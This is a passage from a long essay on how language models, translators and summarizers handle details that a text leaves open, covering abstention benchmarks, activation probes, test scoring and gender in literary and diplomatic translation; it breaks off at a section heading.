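SQuAD 2.0, from 2018, was an early test of the first kind of question. It added questions to an existing set about Wikipedia passages, choosing ones that the passages seem to answer but don't. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) give an example in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*. The passage says that Norman architecture in England came after Anglo-Saxon and before Early Gothic, and the question is what came after Early Gothic. An architectural historian could answer that, but not from this passage. No source answers the question about Lady Macbeth's children, so SQuAD 2.0 tests only part of what a reader of fiction needs.

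BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, tests whether models fill gaps with stereotypes. For example, a question might describe a grandfather and his grandson trying to order a taxi by phone, and ask which of them couldn't use the app. If the passage doesn't settle it, the right answer is "unknown". A second version adds the missing fact, which may go against the stereotype, and the model then has to name the right person. Someone who picks the grandfather in the first version is treating a prejudice as something the writer expected readers to assume.

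*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) includes both tests among its 20 datasets, which together contain more than 35,000 questions. The others include medical questions without the patient's details, moral dilemmas, questions about computer science papers, and sentences with ambiguous pronouns. The researchers also made unanswerable versions of well-known maths and science problems by deleting everything before the final question. They sorted the questions into six types: unknown answers, false premises, out-of-date information, subjective matters, missing context and unclear intent.

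The question of how many children Lady Macbeth had doesn't quite fit any of these types. It resembles a question with missing context, which more information would answer, because one more line from Shakespeare would have settled the number. But Shakespeare is dead and can't add that line, so it also resembles a question with an unknown answer, which no added information would resolve. As the researchers describe them, none of the 20 datasets consists of questions about novels or plays.

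They tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama. Newer models have since overtaken all of them. Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each response was an abstention. It counted "I don't know", a request for clarification, a correction of a false premise, and an answer for each possible reading as abstentions. All four correct replies to the student would therefore pass, but so would four replies of "I don't know".

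The judge's labels matched human labels 88% of the time on half of a sample of 300 responses. The judge's input also included a label for whether abstention was the right response, with a warning that this label might be wrong. If the judge relied on it, the models would look better than they were.

The main measure was *recall*, the share of questions calling for abstention on which a model abstained. It ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions, such as those about future events, to almost zero on the medical questions without patient details. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Models that answered more questions correctly weren't reliably better at abstaining either. They were better on the shortened maths problems but worse on questions whose answers had changed since the models were trained.

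### The effect of reasoning training

A *reasoning model* is trained to write out a long series of steps before it answers. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models on which they were based, and report that abstention was 24% worse on average in the reasoning models, even though working step by step gives a model more chances to notice that a number is missing. Abstention was worse even in maths and science, where the extra training had made the models more accurate.

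They then varied how much one of these models could write before it had to answer, from 512 to 4,096 *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Raising the limit made its answers more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same on one set of maths problems and got worse on another. Changing the amount of reasoning had mixed results with OpenAI's o1.

The written reasoning often expressed doubts that were missing from the final answer. When the researchers let the judge read the reasoning too, it found more abstentions, but more of them were on questions that did have an answer. Some reasoning models habitually write "wait" partway through their reasoning, so doubt expressed there may be only weak evidence that the model is unsure.

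The most likely explanation is how developers train these models. Kirichenko and colleagues examined Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. Abstention generally improved during the early stages and declined in the last one, which rewards answers that a program can check, as in maths. If every training problem has a correct answer, training never rewards a model for pointing out that a problem has none. But the early stages had already made the models worse at handling missing context. The researchers think this may be because the training data contained too few examples with missing context.

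### Signs of unanswerability inside the model

If a model's reasoning contains doubts that its answer leaves out, the problem may be how it handles those doubts. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested this on five reasoning models with maths problems made unsolvable, for instance by deleting a condition. They told the models not to add assumptions and to answer "I don't know" if information was missing. The best model abstained on only 54% of the problems in the main set, and the worst on 17%.

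The models failed either by making up the missing information or by never finishing. In a problem about buying an appliance through a television advertisement, one model added a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentioned, then calculated the saving. In a problem that used an undefined mathematical operation, a model repeatedly wrote that the operation was undefined, then tried another approach, until it ran out of tokens.

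The researchers interrupted the models partway through their reasoning and asked for an answer. In more than half of the cases where the reasoning would otherwise have continued endlessly, the model could then correctly abstain. This is suggestive, but the researchers could interrupt at many points in each problem, so a model had many chances to give the right reply. They also asked the models to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and the models often gave the right reason. But in asking this, they told the model that the problem was unanswerable, which it was supposed to notice for itself.

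Their better evidence comes from the models' *activations*, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. They trained a simple classifier to tell solvable from unsolvable problems using only these numbers. Its accuracy rose as the reasoning went on and was mostly above 80% by the end. So the activations contain information about whether a problem can be solved, even when the answer doesn't reflect it. The word "knowingly" in the title goes further than this evidence supports, since a classifier can pick up a pattern that the model never uses.

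Lavi and colleagues went a step further by changing the activations. They gave two models passages with questions, some answerable and some not, and averaged the activations for each kind. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction:

**v** = (average for unanswerable questions) − (average for answerable questions)

To classify a new question, they scaled the direction **v** to length 1 and computed **h** · **v**, which measures how far the question's activations **h** lie along it. They classified the question as unanswerable if the result was above a chosen threshold. On questions from the same dataset, this method identified about 83% of the unanswerable ones, slightly fewer than a trained classifier. On datasets it hadn't seen, its rate fell by an average of 7.4 points, while the classifier's fell by 30.2, so the direction captures something that isn't specific to one dataset.

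When the researchers added enough of **v** to a model's activations, the model abstained in 96% of cases, and when they removed it, the model tended to answer even when the passage was insufficient. The first result is partly due to how they chose **v**. Out of many candidate directions, they kept the one that most increased the chance of the model producing the word "unanswerable". A direction chosen this way may control the tendency to abstain as much as it reflects a judgement about the passage.

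Both studies used small models with public weights, and neither included fiction, but they do suggest a practical remedy. Liu and colleagues monitored the activations of their maths models and intervened when a problem looked unsolvable. Abstention in the weakest model rose from 17% to 61%, and its accuracy on solvable problems fell by only about one point.

### Looking it up

Web search can also make models less likely to leave a question open. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from 2024 and 2025 on 1,188 questions, half of which had no answer. The unanswerable questions included how many eggs tigers lay and what the capital of Georgia is, without specifying the country or the American state. With search, the models' average accuracy on the answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but their abstention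 rate on the unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%.

Much of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, whose abstention rate dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The average for the other eight fell from 52.7% to 50.2%, though one of them improved slightly. So search helped a good deal with answerable questions and, for most models, did only a little harm on unanswerable ones.

The search results seemed to matter more. Models abstained less than 20% of the time when all the documents they found appeared to support some answer, and about 90% of the time or more when all the documents indicated that there was no answer. But only 13% to 22% of the documents found for unanswerable questions indicated this, because people mostly write down what they know. Some of the difference in abstention may be due to the questions, since documents that call a matter unsettled are probably about famously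 unsettled matters. Adding ten made-up documents indicating that there was no answer to each question raised abstention by only 3.6 points.

This could be a particular problem for fiction. Someone with a theory about Lady Macbeth's child has a reason to publish it, but hardly anyone writes a page to report that a minor character's age is never given. A model that searches for a detail the text omits may therefore find only pages that supply one.

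### Why guessing pays

Tests can encourage models to answer when they shouldn't. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability *p* of being right can expect *p* points from a guess and none from abstaining, so guessing gives it a higher expected score however small *p* is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most tests work like this, and that this is one reason models keep making things up.

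If two models each know the answers to 60 out of 100 questions, the one that guesses the other 40 and gets 8 right scores 68, despite giving 32 false answers. The one that says "I don't know" 40 times scores 60.

The remedy is to subtract something for each wrong answer. If the penalty is *k* points, a guess is worth

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*),

which is more than zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). A test maker who wants models to answer only when they are more than *t* sure should therefore set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*). That is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. With a penalty of 1, the guessing model's score falls to 36 and the other's stays at 60. Any penalty above a quarter of a point would have been enough to put the second model ahead.

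Kalai and colleagues also want the test's instructions to include the threshold, so that a model can adjust to it. Disclosing it is fairer than using a hidden penalty, and resembles the block-building game, where the program could work out when a question was worth asking.

The scheme suits the student's second question better than his first. Zero is a reasonable score for answering "I don't know" when asked for the tenth word of the third act. But "the play doesn't say" is the correct answer to the question about Lady Macbeth's children, so it should earn the full point. Scoring it zero would treat correctly identifying a gap in the text the same as failing to answer.

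A reply that the text does not say is a claim about the text, so it should also carry the same penalty when it is wrong. With a penalty of 3, a model should give this reply only if it is more than 75% sure. At 50%, it would lose a point on average and would do better to reply that it doesn't know.

### Abstaining too often

A test that uses only questions the text doesn't answer has the opposite fault, since a model can get a perfect score by never answering. The invented counts below are for four models asked 100 questions about a story that answers only 50 of them.

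| Model | Says "the text doesn't say" to the 50 open questions | Says it to the 50 answered questions | Answers correctly | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Never answers | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Timid | 48 | 30 | 19 | 67 |
| Careful | 40 | 5 | 41 | 81 |

Recall alone ranks the model that never answers first, at 100%, and the timid model above the careful one, at 96% to 80%. But the timid model says that the story leaves open 30 questions that it in fact settles. A student who believed this would look for meaning in omissions that the author never made.

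*Precision*, the share of a model's abstentions that were right, partly measures this. It is 89% for the careful model, 62% for the timid one and 50% for the one that never answers. But precision also depends on how many questions the story leaves open. If it had left 90 of the 100 open, a model that never answered would have a precision of 90%. The third column of the table is a better measure because it counts needless abstentions only among the questions that the story answers.

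Kirichenko and colleagues measured precision but concentrated on recall because precision was generally high. The models they tested therefore seem to have failed to abstain when they should more often than they abstained when they shouldn't. Attempts to correct this can also make models less accurate on answerable questions. When Xie and colleagues put examples of good abstention in the prompt, the average abstention rate of six models rose from 50.2% to 63.4%, but their accuracy on answerable questions fell from 71.4% to 69.6%. The gain seems worth the loss, but a test that reported only abstention rates would not have shown the loss.

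### What is harder about fiction

To test a model on stories, someone has to decide which questions a story leaves open. A story can answer a question implicitly, so it isn't enough to look for questions that no sentence answers. For example, a model would be wrong to reply "the play doesn't say" when asked whether Lady Macbeth has given birth.

Deleting a sentence doesn't reliably create a gap either, since the rest of the story may still imply what the sentence stated. Labels can be wrong even for factual questions. Kirichenko and colleagues dropped one dataset because many of its supposedly unanswerable questions could be answered without any passage. Lavi and colleagues examined cases where their method had failed and found that the label was wrong in 26% of them. For stories, the label can also depend on the marker's theory of fiction. A marker who agrees with Friend might accept an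 answer about Lady Macbeth's children based on the son of Gruoch, the historical Lady Macbeth, whereas one who follows Doležel would not.

A second difficulty is that models have been trained on famous stories and on what critics have written about them. A model that replies that Lady Macbeth had one son may be repeating an essay rather than filling the gap itself. Even a correct reply that the play doesn't say may come from the many discussions of the question, so it reveals little about how the model would read an unfamiliar story. RepLiQA, one of the datasets that Lavi and colleagues used, avoids this problem because its documents were written specially and cover things that can't be found on the web, such as a café's Saturday walks in a town called Newville. New short stories would serve the same purpose. The test could ask about something that each story states, something that it only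 implies and something that it leaves open, so that a model couldn't do well by treating all three the same way.

Third, most existing tests of how models understand stories accept only one answer. In *NARRABENCH*, Hamilton, Wilkens and Piper (2025) surveyed 78 benchmarks related to narrative and found usable data for 39, 37 of which set a single correct answer. They also list 50 things that a full set of tests should measure, and estimate that existing benchmarks cover about 27% of them. Suspense, curiosity and surprise, which Sternberg thought depended on gaps, are among those the benchmarks barely cover.

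Hamilton and colleagues want more tests that allow for a range of answers, because readers disagree about things like a character's motives. Such tests would help with ambiguity but might not help with gaps. If thirty readers each gave a different answer about what happened to Lady Macbeth's child, a test that accepted any of those answers would reward a model for making up a fate, unless one of the answers was "the play doesn't say."

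### Both readings of a line

One recent test does require models to leave something open. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) asked 17 models 236 questions written by linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. Each question came with an ideal answer. In one, a speaker says he has a ton of backstory to explain, and his friend replies, "Drop the lore man." The friend may mean "tell me the backstory" or "leave it out", and an answer gets full credit only if it gives both readings.

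DeepSeek R1 interpreted the four words to mean that the friend didn't want to hear the backstory, and added that he was impatient. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview interpreted them as an invitation to tell everything. It mentioned the other meaning of "drop" but ruled it out. These opposite interpretations support the view that the words allow both. A reader could fairly think Gemini's interpretation more likely, because people now often use "drop" to mean "release", as with a new song, but that isn't a reason to rule out the other.

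The benchmark includes some of the strongest models of 2026. Human assessors gave Claude Fable 5 an overall score of 72.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 64.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 59.9%. These scores cover every kind of question in the benchmark, including logic and grammar, so they don't measure how often the models abstain. Together, the three models received full credit on 73.3% of the skills tested in logic questions, but only 52.5% of those tested in questions about literary and other texts. Only one assessor marked each answer, and could see which model had written it, so small differences between models mean little.

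The models had particular trouble with familiar texts. One question quotes Othello's declaration that chaos will come again when he no longer loves Desdemona, and asks how the speech shows his jealous suspicions. He has none at that point in the play, so the right response is to reject the premise. The 17 models averaged 25.4% on the group of questions that includes misleading premises and altered quotations. Foster and colleagues observe that models often gave a familiar interpretation without checking it against the words of the passage. A model that does this will probably also give a familiar interpretation where Shakespeare left a line out.

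### Invention as storytelling

Some researchers suspect that models fill gaps because they have learned to tell stories. On this view, a false answer is a confabulation, in which the model adds whatever would make a coherent account, much as people in the imagery experiments may have added a shirt and jeans. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used a tool that separates a model's activations into thousands of *features*, picked out the features that were more active the more a text resembled a story, and switched them off.

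Switching off the features linked to characters affected storytelling. When asked for a story about repairing a bicycle, Llama gave general advice on bicycle repair. Both models also became worse at choosing the right ending for a short English story. Their accuracy fell by 9.1 and 6.4 percentage points more than when the researchers switched off the same number of random features.

If invention were a form of storytelling, the models should also have become more truthful. They did improve on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 2.8 and 2.5 points compared with the random features. But on FaithDial, which tests whether a model prefers replies that stick to the information supplied, Gemma became 2 points worse and Llama showed no clear change. BEGIN, which also concerns replies supported by a source, showed no clear effect on either model. FaithDial and BEGIN test more directly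 than TruthfulQA whether a model adds things to a text, so the results give the idea little support.

All three tests compared the probability each model assigned to a set of fixed replies, so the models never wrote freely. A model can become more likely to select a truthful reply from a list without inventing less when it writes its own. The results for story endings also suggest that switching off these features would be a poor way to stop gap-filling, since a model needs to follow a story to detect what the story leaves out.

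## Translation when grammar demands an answer

A model answering a question about a text can reply that the answer isn't in the text. A translator often can't leave a detail open as the author did, because the grammar of the new language may require it. The English sentence "I am happy" doesn't show whether a man or a woman is speaking. In Italian a man says *sono contento* and a woman *sono contenta*, so the translator has to pick one or reword the sentence.

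In *On Linguistic Aspects of Translation* (1959), the linguist Roman Jakobson argued that any language can express what another can, but that languages differ in what they require speakers to express. To put "I hired a worker" into Russian, a translator needs to know whether the worker was a man or a woman. Russian has no articles, so someone translating into English has to choose between "a worker" and "the worker" even though the original doesn't specify which.

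### *Sphinx* in French and English

In Anne Garréta's French novel *Sphinx* (1986), a theology student who becomes a nightclub DJ narrates their love affair with a dancer called A***. Garréta never reveals the sex of either lover. Kenyon Review's *A Genre beyond Gender* (2016) reports that she calls this rule the "Turing constraint". The name recalls the party game behind Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. In the game, a questioner has to work out which of two hidden players is a woman.

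Emma Ramadan, whose English translation appeared in 2015, explains the difficulties in an interview, Asymptote's *A*** And I* (2016). French adjectives usually agree in gender with the person they describe, so Garréta couldn't write that A*** was black without choosing between *noir* and *noire*. Some common verbs, including "go", also agree with their subject in the everyday past tense. HuffPost points out that Garréta's substitutes for "go", such as wandering and roaming, helped to shape the narrator's character.

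French possessives gave Garréta more freedom. *Son bras* can mean "his arm" or "her arm", because *son* agrees with the arm and not with its owner. She could therefore describe A***'s body for a page at a time. Those passages call for "his" or "her" in English, whereas "A*** was black" doesn't reveal gender. In *The Love Object*, Mars-Jones (2015) remarks on the different obstacles to "fluent indeterminacy" in the two languages.

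Ramadan's main solution was to recast sentences. Szabó, in *Sphinx's Triple Translation*, quotes the narrator's recollection of A***'s body: "I used to love watching it move, hips and back swaying in rhythm." Ramadan also kept some of Garréta's indirect phrasing where English didn't need it. The narrator still says "Black skin white skin: our looks were against us", although an English narrator could have said who was black and who was white.

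Ramadan couldn't keep everything in translation. Garréta often used the *passé simple*, a literary past tense that avoids the agreement problem and makes the narrator sound bookish. English has no such tense, so Ramadan used more elevated vocabulary and added an allusion to Shakespeare.

The omission seems worth this trouble. Ramadan argues that readers can't attribute the lovers' difficulties to unequal power between men and women, so they have to look for other causes. If a translator made A*** a woman, readers could decide that A*** says little because men silence women. In *Building the Labyrinth* (The Millions, 2016), Ramadan adds that the missing gender lets readers focus on the lovers' other differences, most of which also turn out not to matter.

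Many French reviewers in 1986 didn't notice that anything was missing. Ramadan counts this as a success, because the book is about a love affair, not a puzzle. This is a problem for the objection, since readers who took the DJ for a man and never thought about it would have lost little if a translator had written "he". But those readers could still go back to Garréta's text and find that the gender was their own assumption, which readers of the altered translation couldn't do.

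Ramadan filled the gap too, and admits that she imagined both lovers with genders, partly because she knew that Garréta was a lesbian and a DJ. When she asked what Garréta had imagined, Garréta replied that she had constructed the characters without gender and was hiding nothing. Ramadan calls them "people whose genders we happen not to know" in Poetry Foundation's *Emma Ramadan Talks About Translating & Writing Genderless Characters* (2016). Garréta's view is closer to Doležel's, that fictional worlds have real gaps, and Ramadan's is closer to Ryan's, that readers treat such worlds as complete. The disagreement didn't affect the translation, because Ramadan kept what she imagined out of it.

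### *Written on the Body* in other languages

Translators working from English face the same problem with Jeanette Winterson's *Written on the Body* (1992). Its narrator, who has had both girlfriends and boyfriends, falls in love with a married woman, Louise, and never says whether they are a man or a woman. This is easier in English than following Garréta's rule was in French, because "I" doesn't reveal gender and Louise can be "she".

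How hard it is to keep the narrator's sex hidden when translating Winterson's novel depends on the language. In French, "I loved her" is *je l'ai aimée*, where the ending agrees with Louise and doesn't show the narrator's sex. "I was tired" is harder, because the adjective has to be masculine (*fatigué*) or feminine (*fatiguée*). In Polish, past-tense verbs show the speaker's sex, so a man says *kochałem* for "I loved" and a woman says *kochałam*. A Polish translator who keeps Winterson's past tense has to choose between these forms whenever the narrator is the subject of a verb. Polish verbs don't show the speaker's sex in the present tense, so the translator could move the story into the present, but then it would no longer read as a memory.

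Finnish has the opposite difficulty. It has one pronoun, *hän*, for "he" and "she", so a Finnish translator of *Sphinx* could leave A***'s sex open without trying. But Finnish writers often leave a person's sex unstated by accident, so the omission is less likely to be deliberate and readers would have much less reason to notice it. The translation would preserve the gap but lose most of what French readers could infer from it.

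### "From territories"

The UN Security Council passed Resolution 242 in November 1967, five months after Israel captured Sinai, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights in the Six-Day War. The English text calls for "withdrawal of Israel armed forces from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French text has *des territoires occupés*, "from the occupied territories".

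An English writer can leave out the article before a plural noun, so the phrase can mean all of the territories or only some. French has no equally neutral form. In this sentence *des territoires* means "from the territories", while *de territoires* would have suggested "from some territories" more strongly than the English does.

Israel and its supporters argue that the resolution doesn't require a complete withdrawal. Britain drafted it in English, and a rival draft from India, Mali and Nigeria that demanded withdrawal from "all the territories" was not adopted. Lord Caradon, the British ambassador who sponsored the text, later said he left out "the" on purpose because the pre-war lines were unsatisfactory. The resolution also mentions "secure and recognized boundaries", which suggests that the boundaries were not yet settled.

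Arab governments, among others, have read Security Council Resolution 242 as requiring withdrawal from all the captured land. The preamble stresses "the inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war". After the vote, the French delegate told the Council that the French text was equally authentic and left no room for ambiguity. The absence of "the" before "territories" in the English text also does not mean "some". For example, a swimming pool notice telling people to remove their belongings from lockers at closing time applies to every locker.

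Those who favour complete withdrawal can add that only this reading fits both texts, since the English can mean all the territories and the French can hardly mean only some of them. The other side can answer that an article supplied by a translator can't enlarge what the Council negotiated in English. The second argument seems stronger the more the unanimous vote depended on the vagueness. In that case the English wording signalled that the extent of the withdrawal was still to be negotiated, and the French text removed that signal. But if the Council meant all the land, the French only states what the English implied.

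### Explicitation

*Explicitation* means stating outright in a translation what the original left implicit. Shoshana Blum-Kulka proposed in *Shifts of Cohesion and Coherence in Translation* (1986) that translators tend towards it whichever languages they work with. She was thinking mainly of the links between sentences. A translator may add "therefore", or repeat a name where the original has a pronoun, although the new language doesn't require it. She suggested that this happens because translators have to interpret a text before rewriting it, and some of their interpretation gets into the translation. Viktor Becher argued in 2010 that researchers should drop this explanation, since more ordinary causes, such as differences between languages and the wish to be understood, could account for the additions.

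In *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*, Vasileva and Sim (2026), who work for the machine translation business Language Weaver, tried to separate useful explicitation from invention in translations by language models. One of the useful additions is in an Italian translation of a sentence about a long wait in a British hospital's "A&E", which the model translated as the Italian for "emergency room". British readers already know what A&E is, so the addition only gave Italian readers the same knowledge. The paper's main example of an invention is a Dutch translation of a sentence about "its nuclear and ballistic missile program", in which the model added that the programme was North Korea's, though the English sentence doesn't name the country.

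They also approve of an Italian version of "Al's was around the corner" that translates "Al's" as a shop. This is right only if the surrounding text shows that Al runs a shop, because "Al's" could also be a bar or Al's flat.

People can often tell explicitation from invention, but Vasileva and Sim found it much harder to detect inventions automatically. One of their programs, which couldn't tell the two apart, matched the words of a translation with those of the original and flagged any run of two or more words without a match. Translators had marked additions in 22 of 197 Italian translations. The program caught 17 of these and missed the other five because each addition was a single word, such as the one that turned "a view of the sea" into a breathtaking view. It also raised 59 false alarms. Only three of them were strictly explicitation, and many of the others came from faulty matching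 or ordinary differences in phrasing.

The A&E example suggests that an addition helps if it gives new readers something the first readers could work out. This rule excludes most gap-filling, but it allows some harmful additions. In Hemingway's *Hills Like White Elephants*, a man presses a woman to have an operation that neither of them names. Readers can infer that it is an abortion, so a translator who wrote "abortion" would fill no gap, but would still spoil the conversation, because readers learn a good deal about the couple from their avoidance of the word.

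### What machines do with people of unstated gender

Zahraei and Emami (2025), in *Translate With Care*, tested translation into English from six languages that use one pronoun for "he" and "she": Persian, Indonesian, Finnish, Turkish, Estonian and Azerbaijani. Each of their 3,950 short items mentions two people and then uses a pronoun for one of them. Some items include a clue to which person is meant. In an Indonesian item, Isabella likes sport, Ali likes music, and *dia* wants to become a professional athlete, so the translation should have "she". A Finnish item with no such clue mentions a Muslim king and a Christian queen and adds that *hän* is helpful and kind. Their model answer is "One is helpful and kind."

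A 2023 version of GPT-4 was right on 89.3% of the items with a clue but only 36.0% of all items. About 40% of the items had a clue, so it must have failed nearly all the others. Google Translate scored 55.5% on items with a clue and 22.2% overall. In sentences about leadership and professional success, both systems chose masculine pronouns four to six times as often as feminine ones.

Zahraei and Emami then trained a smaller model, mBART-50, on some of the items. It reached 87.6% on the test set, against 35.4% for GPT-4, but its translations of ordinary text became slightly worse.

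Their model answer, "One is helpful and kind," is also flawed because it adds a hint, absent from the Finnish, that the other isn't. They preferred "one" because "they" can be plural, so a system that wrote "they" wouldn't have matched the answer even where an English reader would have understood it. The items are also closer to ambiguities than to gaps, since each has two definite candidates.

Rescigno, Vanmassenhove and Monti (2026), in *ConGA*, studied translation from English into Italian, where the grammar asks for more than the source provides. An annotator marked 1,559 references to people in the English sentences, and 909 of them gave no indication of gender. The translations came from TowerInstruct, a 7-billion-parameter language model tuned for translation, and from mBART. Where the two systems gave such a person a gender, the results were:

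| System | Masculine | Feminine | Share masculine |
|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct | 215 | 35 | 86% |
| mBART | 221 | 29 | 88% |

Many of the other references don't appear in the Italian at all, because Italian often drops the pronoun. There was only one annotator, so some of the labels may be debatable, but hardly enough to explain a ratio of six to one. The systems were also sometimes inconsistent. In one sentence, somebody tells a person of unknown sex, "you're still dry, you're just being nice", and TowerInstruct made the first adjective feminine and the second masculine.

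*Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) found the same masculine default using made-up sentences about people in various jobs, with "he" and "she" replaced by "they". Among the Italian translations that showed a gender, 85% to 86% were masculine for two models and 75% for a third, TowerInstruct, which had been further trained to follow translation instructions.

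Both studies measure bias, not whether a translation leaves gender open where the original does. Rescigno and colleagues treat a lopsided total as an error, but not a single masculine form. A system that picked each person's gender at random with equal odds would pass their test, even though every reader would get a definite man or woman where the author specified neither. Manna and colleagues exclude translations without a detectable gender from their count, so a system gets no credit for avoiding the choice.

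Staliūnaitė, Cheng and Vlachos (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias*, come closer to the objection. They argue that a model should ask for clarification or offer several translations when it can't resolve an ambiguity. They drew 128 translations of each sentence and measured how much these varied, since the variation should be greater when the English leaves a person's gender open. But models that were accurate when the context made the gender clear didn't reliably show more uncertainty when the gender was ambiguous.

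### Evaluations of literary translation

These studies use short passages in which the missing detail is nearly always gender. Evaluations of literary translation use real books, but most don't focus on missing details.

In *Large language models effectively leverage document-level context for literary translation*, Karpinska and Iyyer (2023) hired translators to compare translations of 360 paragraphs from recent novels and mark the errors. GPT-3.5 produced most of the translations, and it did better when it translated a whole paragraph at once than when it went sentence by sentence. The translators still found serious errors, including passages the model had left out.

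Lydia Millet's *A Children's Bible*, one of the novels, shows what a test of openness might look for. In one scene, somebody's mother exclaims over another woman's embarrassing accident, and none of the children will admit to being hers. The published Polish translation doesn't reveal whose mother she is either. It does turn "a kid named Rafe" and "a kid named Sukey" into a boy and a girl, but this is mostly harmless, since Millet soon refers to Sukey as "her" and Rafe is usually a boy's name. A reviewer who counted every added detail as a fault would object to these additions, even though the omission that matters in the scene is whose mother she is.

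More recent work relies on automatic scores. In *Better Literary Translation*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate English literary sentences into Chinese. They divided quality into fluency and "literary effect", which covers things like metaphor and tone, and had another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, score the translations. Such a judge might penalize an invented detail, but openness isn't one of the two qualities it scores. Most of the test consists of single sentences, which can't show whether a narrator's sex stays unstated for a whole novel.

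*Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (Griebel and Underwood, 2026) compares human and machine translations of 106 novels. It measures fluency by how closely a paragraph's grammar resembles that of novels written in English, and faithfulness with COMET-KIWI, a program that gives a translation one score for overall quality. More fluent paragraphs tended to be less faithful, though the link was very weak (a correlation of −0.09 for paragraphs under 100 words and almost none for longer ones). The fluency measure replaces each word with its part of speech, so "his arm" and "her arm" get the same score. A "her" that the original didn't specify might change the COMET-KIWI score, but a single score for the paragraph wouldn't show that the pronoun was the cause.

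Tests of openness exist for short sentences about people, but none of these three literary evaluations reports a separate score for openness. A translator who worked to keep A***'s sex unstated in *Sphinx* might even lose marks for fluency.

### Comparing the remedies

A translator who wants to keep something open has four main options.

| Remedy | What it keeps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral wording, such as "they" or "one" | The omission, and most of the original sentence | It can sound odd or suggest something new |
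| Recasting the sentence | The omission, usually in natural language | Directness or emphasis, and a lot of the translator's time |
| Alternative versions | The reader's knowledge that both are possible | Each version still gives an answer, and the number grows quickly |
| A translator's note | The reader's knowledge that the original is open | It interrupts, and may reveal what the author wanted readers to discover |

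Neutral wording works best when readers won't notice it. The newer gender-neutral pronouns would have preserved the omission in *Sphinx* but changed its meaning. Ramadan considered them but thought them out of place because they would have implied that the lovers were choosing not to discuss their gender.

Recasting avoids this and suits a novel, where the translator has time and can spread the changes over many sentences, but it can also change how the story is told. Words Without Borders observes that Garréta's own grammatical needs had already shaped her plot and characters, so a translator who recasts her sentences is continuing something she began. But a Polish translator who moved *Written on the Body* into the present tense would add a peculiarity that Winterson never chose.

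Offering alternative versions works well when a machine translates a single sentence, because the reader can quickly compare "he" and "she". But a novel with two lovers of unstated sex would need four versions, and a report that mentions ten such people would need 1,024. If somebody copies one version and passes it on, the next reader can't tell that there were others.

A note does the least harm where nobody is reading for the experience. The American writer Daniel Levin Becker suggests in his introduction to *Sphinx*, as The National reports, that the book is better if readers don't know about the rule in advance. Ramadan put her note at the end. A diplomatic text has no surprise to spoil, so the French version of Resolution 242 could have included a footnote saying that the English has no article. The footnote wouldn't have settled how far Israel had to withdraw, but people who read only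 the French would have known that the English left room for argument.

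## Summaries and adaptations that settle open questions

Readers of a translation get almost the whole book, so they can sometimes notice what the author has left out. A summary may keep one word in a hundred, so its readers expect omissions and can infer almost nothing about the original from any one of them. If a summary of *Macbeth* never mentions Lady Macbeth's child, its readers can't tell that Shakespeare left the child's fate open, because they don't know there was a child.

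A summarizer therefore can't convey an informative omission by leaving out the same thing, and has to use extra words to mention the omission. Here are three ways to summarize the death of the Levite's concubine in the story of Gibeah.

| Sentence in the summary | Words | What its readers can learn |
|---|---|---|
| The mob killed the Levite's concubine. | 6 | An answer that the narrator never gave |
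| The Levite's concubine died. | 4 | Nothing about who killed her, or why the summary doesn't name anyone |
| It is never clear whether the mob or the Levite killed his concubine. | 13 | That the narrator left the question open |

"The Levite's concubine died" is the shortest summary, so saving words doesn't always lead a summarizer to invent an answer. But readers will probably assume that the original gave details and the summarizer cut them. Telling readers that the question is open takes seven more words than answering it, and a novel may have dozens of open questions.

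Language models often drop hedges when they paraphrase. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked five models to rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports. One radiologist wrote that lung disease might explain an enlarged space behind a patient's breastbone, but a model's paraphrase gave the disease as the cause. Most of the models made a sentence more certain 1.5 to 2 times as often as they made it less certain. With medical sentences, a small Claude model raised the certainty in 20% of cases after one paraphrase and in 40% after five. Belem and colleagues mention shortening as one possible reason, since dropping a hedge saves words.

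In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) had three models summarize hospital documents for another clinician or rewrite them for the patient. Without special instructions, the models kept the original degree of certainty less than half the time, and about two in five of the phrases tested became definite assertions. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) reports that shortened transcripts of Japanese YouTube videos also tended to lose the speakers' conversational hedges.

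These models had an easier task than someone summarizing a story, because the doctor wrote "possible" and they only had to copy it. Novelists seldom write that something is unclear, so a model has to detect the gap before it can mention it.

### Aliens or strange figures

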